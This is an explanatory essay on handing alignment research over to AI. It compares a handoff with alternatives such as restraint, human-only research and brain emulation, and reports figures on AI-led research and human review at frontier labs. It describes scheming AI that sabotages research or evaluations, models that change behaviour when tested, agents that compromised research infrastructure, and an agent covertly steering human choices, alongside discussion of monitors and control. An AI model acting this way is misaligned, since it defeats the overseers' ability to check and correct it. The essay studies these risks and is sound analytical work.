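# The alternatives to handing alignment research over to AI

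## What is an alignment handoff, and why does its risk depend on the alternative?

An alignment handoff is the point at which AI systems do virtually all the work of making successor AI systems safe, including making strategic decisions. Before a handoff, people do that work themselves or check what AI produces. Afterwards, they can no longer reliably tell whether the AI has done the work well, so they depend on it having done so. A handoff is a near-term possibility. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, AI agents led 26% of research and development work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

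Whether a handoff is too risky depends on what people would do instead, because that would carry risks too.

### Basic terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing those goals in line by line, and a system that behaves well in training may still have learned something other than what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls alignment an open scientific problem. Current research ranges from tools for examining a model's internal workings to methods for using some AI systems to oversee others.

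Scheming is when an AI hides its real goals to gain power later. It is harder to deal with than ordinary error because a schemer has a reason to do well on the tests meant to expose it. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when developers are evaluating them and change their behaviour accordingly, and that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that a schemer doing alignment research could sabotage the work or hold back good research it was able to do.

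Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. People probably could not contain a superintelligent system that pursued the wrong goals. Learning to build one safely may require a lot of difficult research in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. This is Carlsmith's main reason for wanting AI to do much of this research.

A handoff might cause or prevent loss of control, a catastrophe in which people permanently lose the ability to steer or stop AI systems. Official definitions vary, which affects any risk figure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. The definition in the code of practice under the EU's AI Act covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it doesn't require the loss to last. The definition in the International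 AI Safety Report is narrower because it requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. An agent that escaped its test environment for an afternoon might therefore meet only the European definition.

People can also lose control of AI without a rebellion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive form, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because competitors are doing so or because they strongly trust its judgement. A handoff is this kind of delegation, and whether it ends in catastrophe depends largely on whether the AIs still accept correction afterwards.

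### What it means to defer to AI

Deferring to AI means relying on it for work or decisions that people no longer check well enough to catch serious failures. A programmer who accepts a page of code without reading it is deferring on a small scale. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt with Julian Stastny, describes the large-scale version in detail. In Greenblatt's definition, AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, manage risks from outside the project, and make the strategic decisions. The outside risks include rival developers' misaligned AI, foreign adversaries, terrorist misuse, and dangers unconnected with AI. Some writers call this full deference a handoff. In partial deference, AIs work unchecked on some tasks while people still do or check the others.

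According to Greenblatt, a full handoff can go well only if the AIs are not scheming and are good at work that no one can effectively check, such as aligning the next generation of AI or judging when more capable AI is worth the risk. Greenblatt hopes that AIs that start out imperfect but good enough would improve their own alignment and judgement and pass the improvements on to their successors. They would also remain "corrigible", meaning that they would follow the orders of a designated group of people, deal honestly with it, and let it change their instructions. Greenblatt is fairly confident that some such self-improving state exists but unsure how hard it is to reach.

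The same process could also pass on misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned AI agents influence the training of their successors and sabotage the evaluations that would have revealed the problem. Each generation then inherits the misalignment and is more capable than the last. A handoff therefore makes the alignment of the first AIs to take over more important, and this is also what developers find hardest to measure.

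Greenblatt separates two scales that determine how close an arrangement is to a handoff. The first is control, which here means whether people could still contain the AI if it turned out to be hostile. Researchers study this by assuming that the AI is hostile and asking whether their monitoring and restrictions would still hold. The second is reliance, meaning how much people use the AI for and how far they trust its results without checking them. The two can vary separately. For example, one laboratory might let AI write nearly all its software while its monitoring could still catch serious sabotage, and another might require a committee of people to approve every experiment even though it could not contain its AI. Full deference is the far end of both scales, where people could not contain a hostile AI and trust the AI with everything.

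Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, draws a similar distinction in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). People hand over trust when they put AI in a position to seize power if it chose to. They hand over decisions when AI in practice determines what happens, even if a person formally signs off. Kokotajlo compares the second case to a child king whose vizier runs the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would study the vizier. Kokotajlo expects people to hand over trust first, possibly well before they hand over decisions. An organisation could therefore already be exposed to most of the danger while it still has a person in every approval process.

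One critic of these concepts, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet no one says the shareholders have handed over trust to them, because the employees have such strong incentives not to do it. This is a reason not to treat a handoff as a single event with a date. It is a weaker objection to comparing risks, which only requires saying how much control and how much checking each course of action involves. *Handoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, adds other dimensions, including which decisions the AIs make and how easily people could reverse the step.

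### Expert-level AI researchers without a handoff

An "alignment MVP" is an AI that safely performs all the intellectual tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith takes the term from the researcher Jan Leike, who borrowed "MVP" from the business term "minimum viable product". Having such an AI does not in itself amount to a handoff. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for an alignment MVP before an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could do the research too, so it would itself count as an alignment MVP, and building the weaker system can be no harder than building the stronger one. Carlsmith expects it to be much easier, though others dispute this. Once an alignment MVP exists, it can do the remaining research far faster than people could.

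In Carlsmith's usage, a handoff has happened only when people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe and sound. An alignment MVP may still depend on people for this. They could let the AI research proceed without approving each step, evaluate the results, and intervene only when they find a problem. In principle this could work even with AI researchers well above human level, but it fails if people find the problem too late. Supervision may also slow the research, which a developer under competitive pressure will be reluctant to accept. So "AI does the alignment research" can describe either a handoff or one of the main alternatives to it.

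### The risk difference

Suppose an expert judges that a handoff carries a 15% risk of loss of control. That figure settles nothing about whether to go ahead until someone states the risk of what would happen otherwise. The course of events with which people compare a handoff is the baseline, and the quantity that bears on the decision is the risk difference:

risk difference = P(catastrophe with the handoff) − P(catastrophe under the baseline)

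A positive result means that the handoff adds risk, and a negative one means that it removes risk. With invented figures, the same handoff can do either:

- If the baseline risk is 30%, the difference is 15% − 30% = −15 percentage points, and the handoff is the safer course.
- If the baseline risk is 5%, the difference is 15% − 5% = +10 percentage points, and the handoff is the more dangerous course.

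The AI is the same in both lines. Tests of its alignment mainly help estimate the first probability, while the second depends more on rival companies, governments, and how fast people can do research without handing it over to AI.

The subtraction makes sense only if both probabilities count the same catastrophe over the same period. An estimate of handoff risk might cover only betrayal by the AIs that take over the research, or it might also include the chance that they fail to stop a rival's AI from escaping control months later. If the baseline includes rivals' AIs and the handoff estimate doesn't, the comparison is biased towards the handoff. The period matters because of background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI, such as nuclear war. Anyone concerned with every kind of catastrophe has to count this risk for each year the comparison covers, whether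 or not the handoff happens, but someone concerned only with loss of control can ignore it.

Much of the writing on handoff already compares it with an alternative, though the alternative isn't always stated. Greenblatt argues that with little enough time left, deferring to AIs could make sense even if they are probably scheming, and notes that the next developer in line might well do worse. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that a definitive solution to alignment could take many years, and that light regulation and strong competition mean no one can count on waiting that long before starting to use early human-level AI. A reader who believes that governments could enforce a slowdown may therefore reject the conclusion without disputing anything technical. Carlsmith wants a very large effort to automate alignment research, but grants that if extreme restraint were possible,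 it would probably be sensible to get as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which would plausibly be human labour for a while.

Some people distrust this way of reasoning altogether. One reply to Kokotajlo's post urged others not to treat handing over trust to untrustworthy AI as reasonable merely because it will probably happen. This objection has some merit, because a bleak enough baseline makes almost any handoff look attractive, and a developer that wants to proceed has a motive to assume one. Critics can challenge that assumption only if the developer has described the baseline in some detail.

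### What a baseline has to specify

"No handoff" is too vague to have a probability of catastrophe. A usable baseline specifies at least four things:

- Who does the alignment work. This could be people alone, people with AI tools, or enhanced human labour, which means work by people whom technology has made more capable, or by emulated human minds running on computers.
- What happens to AI capabilities in the meantime. Greenblatt would welcome slower progress that left more time to prepare a handoff, but thinks it would be bad to put off the preparation while building ever more powerful AI. Both courses postpone the handoff, and their risks could be very different.
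- What other developers do. A developer acting alone has only its lead time, the period for which it can slow down before a rival catches up. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a safety-minded company in first place, assumes a lead of between one and twelve months.
- How the arrangement ends. A pause might end in a handoff or in a transition to enhanced human labour. It might also never end, and Carlsmith treats giving up superintelligence entirely as the limiting case of a sustained pause. A handoff may not be final either: *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) raises the possibility that the AIs would later return decisions to people.

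There are four main alternatives to a handoff now. People could continue alignment research at human pace while AI capabilities keep advancing. Governments or developers could deliberately slow, pause or limit the development of more capable AI (capability restraint). People could confine AI to narrow assistance, setting its direction and giving it bounded tasks whose results they can check. Or they could hand off later, once they had better evidence or safeguards.

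People who oppose a handoff today may want to refuse it permanently or only delay it. Those who would refuse permanently believe that no future evidence of alignment would be good enough. They need an arrangement that can last, perhaps one built on the strictly controllable "tool" AI that Keep The Future Human describes. Others want more time first. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario written as a recommendation, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A delay still leaves the risk of the eventual handoff, so the case for it depends on how much safer the extra years make that handoff. A permanent refusal avoids that risk, but it has to hold in every later year and for every developer able to build such systems.

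## If no one decides to hand over, will it happen anyway?

A company can reach a handoff without deciding on one, by delegating one kind of task after another until people no longer do or check anything important. Pistillo and colleagues call this whole process "Handoff" and divide it into three parts: doing the research work, reviewing what AI agents do, and making decisions. By late 2026, agents at the leading companies were doing much of the research work and nearly all the first-pass safety monitoring, while people still made the major decisions.

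### Doing the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, found that AI "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. The term comes from the research group Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. When AI "leads", an agent completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. One level down, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the judgement calls and fit the pieces together. In August, more than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous.

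A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so AI did much of the measuring too. The jump from under 1% in February may also exaggerate the change, because more than 60% of the work sits just below the "leads" level and a modest gain in reliability could move a lot of it up to that level. The figure could soon jump again for the same reason.

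Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. By November the share was above 90%. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August, and Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November. OpenAI measures agent effort by running time, so an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. Agents also still needed help. On successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people intervened at least once in more than half of cases.

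### Reviewing the work

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at these companies. For Anthropic, they derive a share of one in every one to two million transcripts. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total must be 50 to 100 million, and people read about 50 of them. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions reached human reviewers.

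These figures cover only dedicated safety review, in which someone reads a transcript because a monitor has flagged it. They leave out engineers reading an agent's code before accepting it, which evidently still happens a lot, because Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck. The Anthropic figure also covers only the company's most-used internal platform. The figures therefore don't show that people check only one in a million pieces of AI work.

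Having people review only a tiny share of the work amounts to deferring only if the checks would miss a serious failure. Good monitors that passed the 50 worst cases to people might be enough. The companies have published little evidence on this. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. This would come close to measuring deference directly. US airport security runs a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds.

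Reviewers also have to act in time. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of 5,000 flags would also take almost two years to clear at 50 transcripts a week, though a company could presumably move faster in an emergency.

### Making the decisions

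People have given up the least control over high-level decisions. At OpenAI, they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write. Pistillo and colleagues agree that people still make the consequential decisions, but their summary goes further than this evidence. In it, they take the 26% figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions, although people still approve the results when AI "leads" a task. They also write that companies expect a complete handoff in 2027 or 2028. One of their two sources for this is OpenAI's post, which sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but that researcher would work under human supervision.

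AI is nevertheless getting better at the smaller choices that make up research. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the AI's suggestion was preferred only about 20% of the time.

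A person may sign off on a decision without really being the one who makes it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. That figure doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway, but it makes Kokotajlo's child king a practical concern.

### Why the remaining human steps come under pressure

Companies have a growing incentive to remove the people who remain. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why: the parts of a process that no one has sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

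1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose one cycle of research takes people 100 hours: 80 doing the work, 15 reviewing it and 5 deciding what to do next. Suppose also that AI can do any of this 20 times as fast. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| What AI does | Hours per cycle | Speed compared with people alone | Share of the cycle taken by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1× | 100% |
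| The work | 24 | 4.2× | 83% |
| The work and the review | 9.75 | 10.3× | 51% |
| Everything | 5 | 20× | 0% |

If the company had started by delegating only the five hours of decisions, its research would have sped up by 5%, but delegating them last nearly doubles the speed. People still take as long to make these decisions as before, but keeping people in that role now slows the research far more. The pressure to delegate is therefore strongest at the step where misaligned AI could do the most damage, since an agent that approves its own plans can steer the whole research programme.

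There are already signs of this pressure. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. One person may be running several sessions at once, so removing people wouldn't necessarily make research five times as fast.

Computing power limits the gain, and OpenAI expects this limit to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. If 10 of the 80 hours of work in the example were training runs that no agent could hurry, delegating the decisions after everything else would speed up research by 33% rather than 95%. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour would have to be about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress, and takes an estimate by Anthropic to imply something like 40 times as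 fast. If Anthropic is right, a company has much less to gain by removing people.

Amdahl's law also describes only a slowdown, which a company without rivals could choose to accept. Competition makes that choice difficult, particularly if companies believe an early lead could become permanent. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expects that avoiding deference will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as AI improves. People might keep responsibility for strategy for a while after AI has taken over the rest, but eventually they would be too slow.

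### How much people still matter

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI helps Google DeepMind's researchers design model architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. In a late November interview, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this help a major factor in recent gains. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, and said that people would keep overseeing it.

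Companies can stop, too, at least briefly. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it put extra security restrictions on its Astra model. The computing power going to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by using other models more. People were plainly still in charge at OpenAI, but restricting one model did little to reduce the total amount of this research.

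Outsiders can't easily tell how far the drift has gone. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The most thorough outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

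### An unplanned handoff as the baseline

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, expect companies to scale up AI capabilities too fast but hand off too late, out of a misplaced desire to keep people involved. They forecast that most companies will never hand off deliberately, but that AI development will become too fast for people to follow, leaving the AIs in charge in practice.

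Handing off late is the cautious choice only if the company also stops making its AI more capable. Greenblatt and Larsen would normally have a leading company stop once its AI was capable enough to take over safety research, spend most of its lead time making that AI trustworthy, and hand off with some time to spare. But they expect capabilities to keep rising while people approve work they understand less and less. Control then passes to more capable AIs, perhaps without anyone having tested whether they are fit to take over. Greenblatt thinks these AIs are more likely to be scheming and harder to contain.

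This forecast is a guess by two people who favour planning for a handoff, and companies may be more careful than it predicts. But even a careful company has to notice when its AI reaches the relevant level, and that is already a matter of judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

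Refusing a planned handoff therefore avoids deference only if something stops the drift. Suppose that a planned handoff carries a 15% risk of loss of control, an unplanned one 25%, and an arrangement that really keeps people in charge 5%. If *q* is the chance that something stops the drift, the risk of refusing is

5% × q + 25% × (1 − q)

With these invented figures, refusing is safer only if *q* is above one half. Someone who compares the planned handoff directly with the 5% assumes that *q* is 1.

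The drift might stop because AI never becomes good enough at research judgement. Anthropic considers a general stall in AI progress possible but unlikely. A company could also reserve certain decisions for people and test whether people really make them. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for some decisions, but has not said which. Doing this would slow a company's research relative to its rivals' unless an agreement or a law bound them too.

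## Could human researchers do the work themselves?

A company that kept alignment research in human hands would be following what Carlsmith calls the "humans-only path". On this path, people do all the core research needed to build an aligned superintelligence, although they may build and study many weaker AI systems along the way. The leading companies would have to take AI out of work that has come to depend on it.

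Carlsmith is not sure anyone ever really expected human researchers to do the work themselves. The older idea was to build a "seed AI" that fell short of superintelligence and would stay aligned as it improved itself, which is itself a way of automating alignment research.

### Why human research might fall behind

Carlsmith argues against relying on people alone by comparing two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better still. In the safety loop, people safely use AI to speed up the work of making the next generation safe. Relying on people alone stops the safety loop but lets the capabilities loop continue. Alignment research then goes only as fast as a small number of people can do it, while capabilities research gets faster with each new model.

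The humans-only path could still succeed if alignment turned out to be easy enough that a little human work solved it, or if superintelligence were decades away for technical reasons. Carlsmith thinks no one can count on either, and neither is under anyone's control. People can, at least in theory, control how fast they let AI advance, so in practice this path depends on capability restraint.

How much restraint the human-only option needs depends on how strong the capabilities loop is, meaning how much AI labour speeds up AI progress. If computing power limits research as tightly as Anthropic's estimate implies, the speedup is modest and human researchers have more time than Carlsmith fears.

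Human researchers must also be able to turn extra time into progress. One commenter on *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, argued that theory no one can test has a poor record, but that testing ideas on a superintelligence means building something that might kill everyone. The commenter preferred theory because, although unlikely to work, it avoids that risk. Carlsmith is more hopeful about experiments on weaker systems, because people often predict behaviour in situations they have never observed. For example, before you hand a friend a butcher's knife, you can be confident they won't stab you. The comparison is weaker for a scheming AI, which behaves well only until it has the power to do harm.

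### Would an alignment MVP always do at least as well?

Carlsmith also argues that the humans-only path is the wrong one to focus on, because people could use an alignment MVP to solve anything they could solve alone. This rests on the earlier premise that an alignment MVP is no harder to build and make safe than an aligned superintelligence. The premise would hold even if only a superintelligence could serve as the MVP, but people would then have to solve the whole problem before getting any help, so the MVP would save them no work. An MVP saves work only if a much weaker system is good enough and also much easier to align.

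Carlsmith doubts the opposite view, that safely automating the best human research is nearly as hard as aligning a superintelligence, because superintelligent abilities would probably create new problems. Building a helper is worthwhile when the task is hard to do alone, the helper would contribute a lot, and building it is much easier than finishing the task. Carlsmith gives folding laundry as a case where it isn't worthwhile.

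Even if the premise holds, the argument shows only that a good route exists, not that companies will take it. Suppose, with invented figures, that aligning a superintelligence takes 10,000 researcher-years of human work and building a safe alignment MVP takes 4,000. A company that builds the safe MVP before handing the rest to its AI saves people 6,000 researcher-years. But if it starts relying on its AI after only 1,000, it is using a system that nobody has yet learned to make safe. According to Carlsmith, much of the resistance to automating alignment research is about this second case. Someone can therefore accept Carlsmith's argument and still think that human research would be safer than the handoff a real company is likely to attempt.

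### How many people work on alignment?

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in September 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures cover only staff at organisations known for AI safety, so they miss many academics and much of the work in China. The undercount may be large, because most of the AI safety papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2026 had no visible link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. AI safety papers made up 8.3% of all papers accepted at those conferences that year, up from 0.3% in 2019.

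The 600 also include many people who don't work on alignment itself. In *PSA*, two safety researchers wrote that very few of their colleagues work directly on aligning superintelligence. They listed the Alignment Research Center, which is a small theoretical group, parts of Google DeepMind, probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, and some scattered academics and independents. Much of the rest of the field tests models for dangerous capabilities, assesses risks, designs controls or works on policy. One reply called the claim about how few people work on alignment a significant overstatement, because it left out work on supervising AI, examining its internal workings and understanding how its training generalises. Counting that work, the commenter put direct alignment research at "a few hundred people".

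This dispute is partly about words, but it matters for the humans-only path. Many of the researchers the post left out are trying to align current models so that those models can help align later ones, which is preparation for an alignment MVP. If people had to do all the alignment research themselves, some of these researchers would need to change what they work on.

### A calculation

If the work could be divided evenly, the time it takes would be

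years needed = researcher-years of work ÷ number of researchers

Nobody knows how many researcher-years it would take to align a superintelligence, so the three job sizes below are invented. The 300-person column is one reading of "a few hundred". The last column starts from 600 people and adds 21% a year, roughly the technical field's growth rate since 2010. Work starts in January 2027.

| Work needed (invented) | 300 people | 600 people | 600 people, growing 21% a year |
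|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 researcher-years | 2033 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 10,000 researcher-years | 2060 | 2043 | 2034 |
| 100,000 researcher-years | 2360 | 2193 | 2045 |

In the scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if no one delayed it. Only the smallest job would be finished before then, and only if the field kept growing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, estimates that AGI, meaning AI that broadly matches human abilities, will probably arrive within five to ten years and almost certainly within twenty. If superintelligence came at the far end of the likely range, in 2036, a growing field would have finished the middle job, but a field that stayed at 600 people would be barely halfway through it. The largest job would be finished just before 2046 if the field kept growing until more than 18,000 people were working on it.

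Delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as the scenario proposes, would give a field of 600 people 7,800 researcher-years instead of 1,800.

The table is probably too optimistic about how much adding researchers would help. Some research has to happen in sequence, because the results of one experiment determine which one to run next. New researchers also need experienced ones to guide them. Training fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count, but the field was already short of senior people to supervise them. A long pause might ease this shortage, since it would free many experienced capabilities researchers to move into alignment.

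### The case for slow human work

Given extreme restraint, even Carlsmith would probably start with human labour, because people trust it most. They trust it partly because they have long experience of how researchers go wrong. Peer review and replication developed to deal with honest mistakes, wishful thinking and occasional fraud, but Carlsmith points out that they have not had to deal with large amounts of deliberate sabotage. A scheming AI could plant flaws designed to stay hidden long after the review. Carlsmith compares this to the difference between an employee who wants a good performance review and one who wants the company to fail. The second employee's work needs much stricter checking.

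Human researchers also differ from one another, so one may notice what another has missed, whereas thousands of copies of one AI could all share the same blind spot. And when people do the research, they understand the results. Carlsmith worries a little that delegating safety work, even to AI that behaves well, would weaken people's understanding of what is going on and make them more dependent on AI.

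Having humans do the research also avoids setting AI to work on subjects such as human psychology, game theory and computer security, which alignment research involves and a hostile AI could exploit. This advantage is fairly small, because current models have already learned about these subjects from the internet.

The main limit of the humans-only path is that it still ends in trusting an AI. That trust is only put off until people switch on a superintelligence, when they have to judge from their own research whether it is safe. Ordinary human error could then be fatal. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, complaining that people have argued for ten years over whether to believe Yudkowsky or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and still can't tell who is right, even though both are honest. If such disagreements survived decades of further research,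 the people in charge could side with the wrong expert. They could avoid the decision only by giving up superintelligence altogether.

### Making people better at research

Ordinary people may not be clever enough to align a superintelligence, or even to build a safe alignment MVP. If so, Carlsmith's alternative is enhanced human labour. This is attractive because people already have human values, whereas developers have to work out how to give AI acceptable ones. But enhanced people would also have to be better researchers than an alignment MVP. Anyone who thinks an alignment MVP would fail needs to explain why enhanced people would succeed.

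Genetic enhancement would raise the abilities of people not yet born. Parents using IVF could choose among embryos by their genes, or scientists might one day edit the embryos. Clinics can already score embryos by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, though these scores predict complex traits poorly. The greater problem is time, since a child conceived in 2027 would not turn 25 until about 2052, later than any of the arrival dates used above. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but in the roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, Greenblatt and Larsen consider this even more speculative than emulating brains and have no good sense of whether it could work.

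Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain and can sometimes send signals back. In principle, they could connect a researcher to software or to other researchers more directly than a screen and keyboard do. Most of the implants tested so far aim to help people with paralysis or other disabilities rather than to improve a healthy expert's reasoning. The hardware is also limited. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that implanted electrode arrays usually record up to 1,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at a time, and that inserting them damages tissue.

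Carlsmith expects biological routes like these to take a long time to develop without help from AI. Even then, biology would limit how fast the enhanced researchers could think and how quickly their numbers could grow. Whole brain emulation is the only form of enhancement Carlsmith knows of that doesn't have these limits.

### How whole brain emulation would work

Whole brain emulation means running a working copy of a brain on a computer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the goal as a model that behaves as a real brain does, and for the same reasons. This is a higher standard than imitation, since a chatbot trained on a scientist's papers might sound like the scientist without sharing the scientist's motives. The hope of getting trustworthy researchers through emulation depends on copying those motives too.

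An emulation needs a scan of a particular brain, recording which neurons connect to which and how strongly. It also needs rules for how neurons respond to signals and how their connections change with experience. Without these rules, the scan can't be run, just as a file of an AI model's weights can't be run without a program.

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, each one takes about 100 bits to describe, so the whole wiring diagram would take up about 2 petabytes. Collecting that information is much harder than storing it. The scan destroys the brain, because technicians have to preserve it chemically, cut it up and image it at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. At current speeds, scanning with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost something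 like $100 billion. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue 16- to 24-fold so that light microscopes can show the synapses. If engineers can combine it with the fastest existing optics, the scan might take 16,000 machine-years, or one year with 16,000 microscopes running at once, and the equipment might cost perhaps $4 billion.

Scientists understand the rules less well. They have good equations for how a neuron fires over milliseconds, but a poor grasp of how synapses change over hours and days. The methods that show synapses in enough detail work only on dead tissue, so no one can use them to compare the same synapse before and after learning. Most existing models therefore keep the connections fixed. A human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories, which would make it useless as a researcher.

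### Where brain emulation stands

No one has fully emulated even a worm. Scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, for nearly forty years, but the best recordings of its neural activity cover only half of those neurons, for a few minutes. In 2024 a team at Berkeley modelled all 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain and reproduced how it responds to sugar, but they silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere. For mice, researchers have modelled only regions, such as a 50,000-neuron column of the visual cortex.

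Also in 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI. Schons calls this the closest thing so far to a true human brain model. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so their model was the size of a human brain but didn't copy any one person's.

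Mapping is improving quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust projected that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly for people to correct the computer's tracing of neurons. Schons now thinks it could take five years and $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, coloured labels for individual neurons and AI that does the correcting. Recording what neurons do is progressing more slowly, and the gap is widening, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025). In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, which makes the field about as small as alignment research.

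### How long it might take

Without help from very advanced AI, emulation would probably come too late. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* quotes an estimate from Schons, who suggests that a first human model could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though it could take another 20 to 50 years. The estimate assumes that scientists first succeed with a much smaller brain. Schons took up the subject hoping to make AI safer, but is now less sure that emulation will do so because AI is advancing so fast.

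Powerful AI could shorten the wait. According to the memo, the remaining delays after AGI would mostly be physical ones:

- working out the rules, which involves growing neurons in the laboratory: 3 to 12 months
- testing the whole method on mice: 2 to 4 months
- scanning a human brain: 2 to 4 months

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they take 7 to 20 months. The memo's estimate assumes that a superintelligence has already removed every obstacle that isn't physical, so anyone hoping to use emulated people to make superintelligence safe would need a superintelligence first.

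Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap starts from less capable AI and estimates, with very low confidence, that emulation would take longer, at three to five years. It assumes huge amounts of AI labour, spending that might reach trillions of dollars, and perhaps the use of emergency government powers. The roadmap gives its leading company a lead of at most one year, and it calls emulation almost hopeless for a company in that position. Carlsmith likewise expects most versions of this route to need significant capability restraint.

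### Could people rely on emulated researchers?

Emulations would be expensive to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and think at most about five times as fast as a person. Running 100 emulated researchers all year would cost between $18 billion and $70 billion. If they needed as much rest as other people, they would do at most about as much work as 500 ordinary researchers. They might still be worth having if they were all copies of an exceptional scientist, and the cost could fall. But Carlsmith values emulation as a fast form of human labour that can be scaled up, and only a very rich project could scale it up at these prices.

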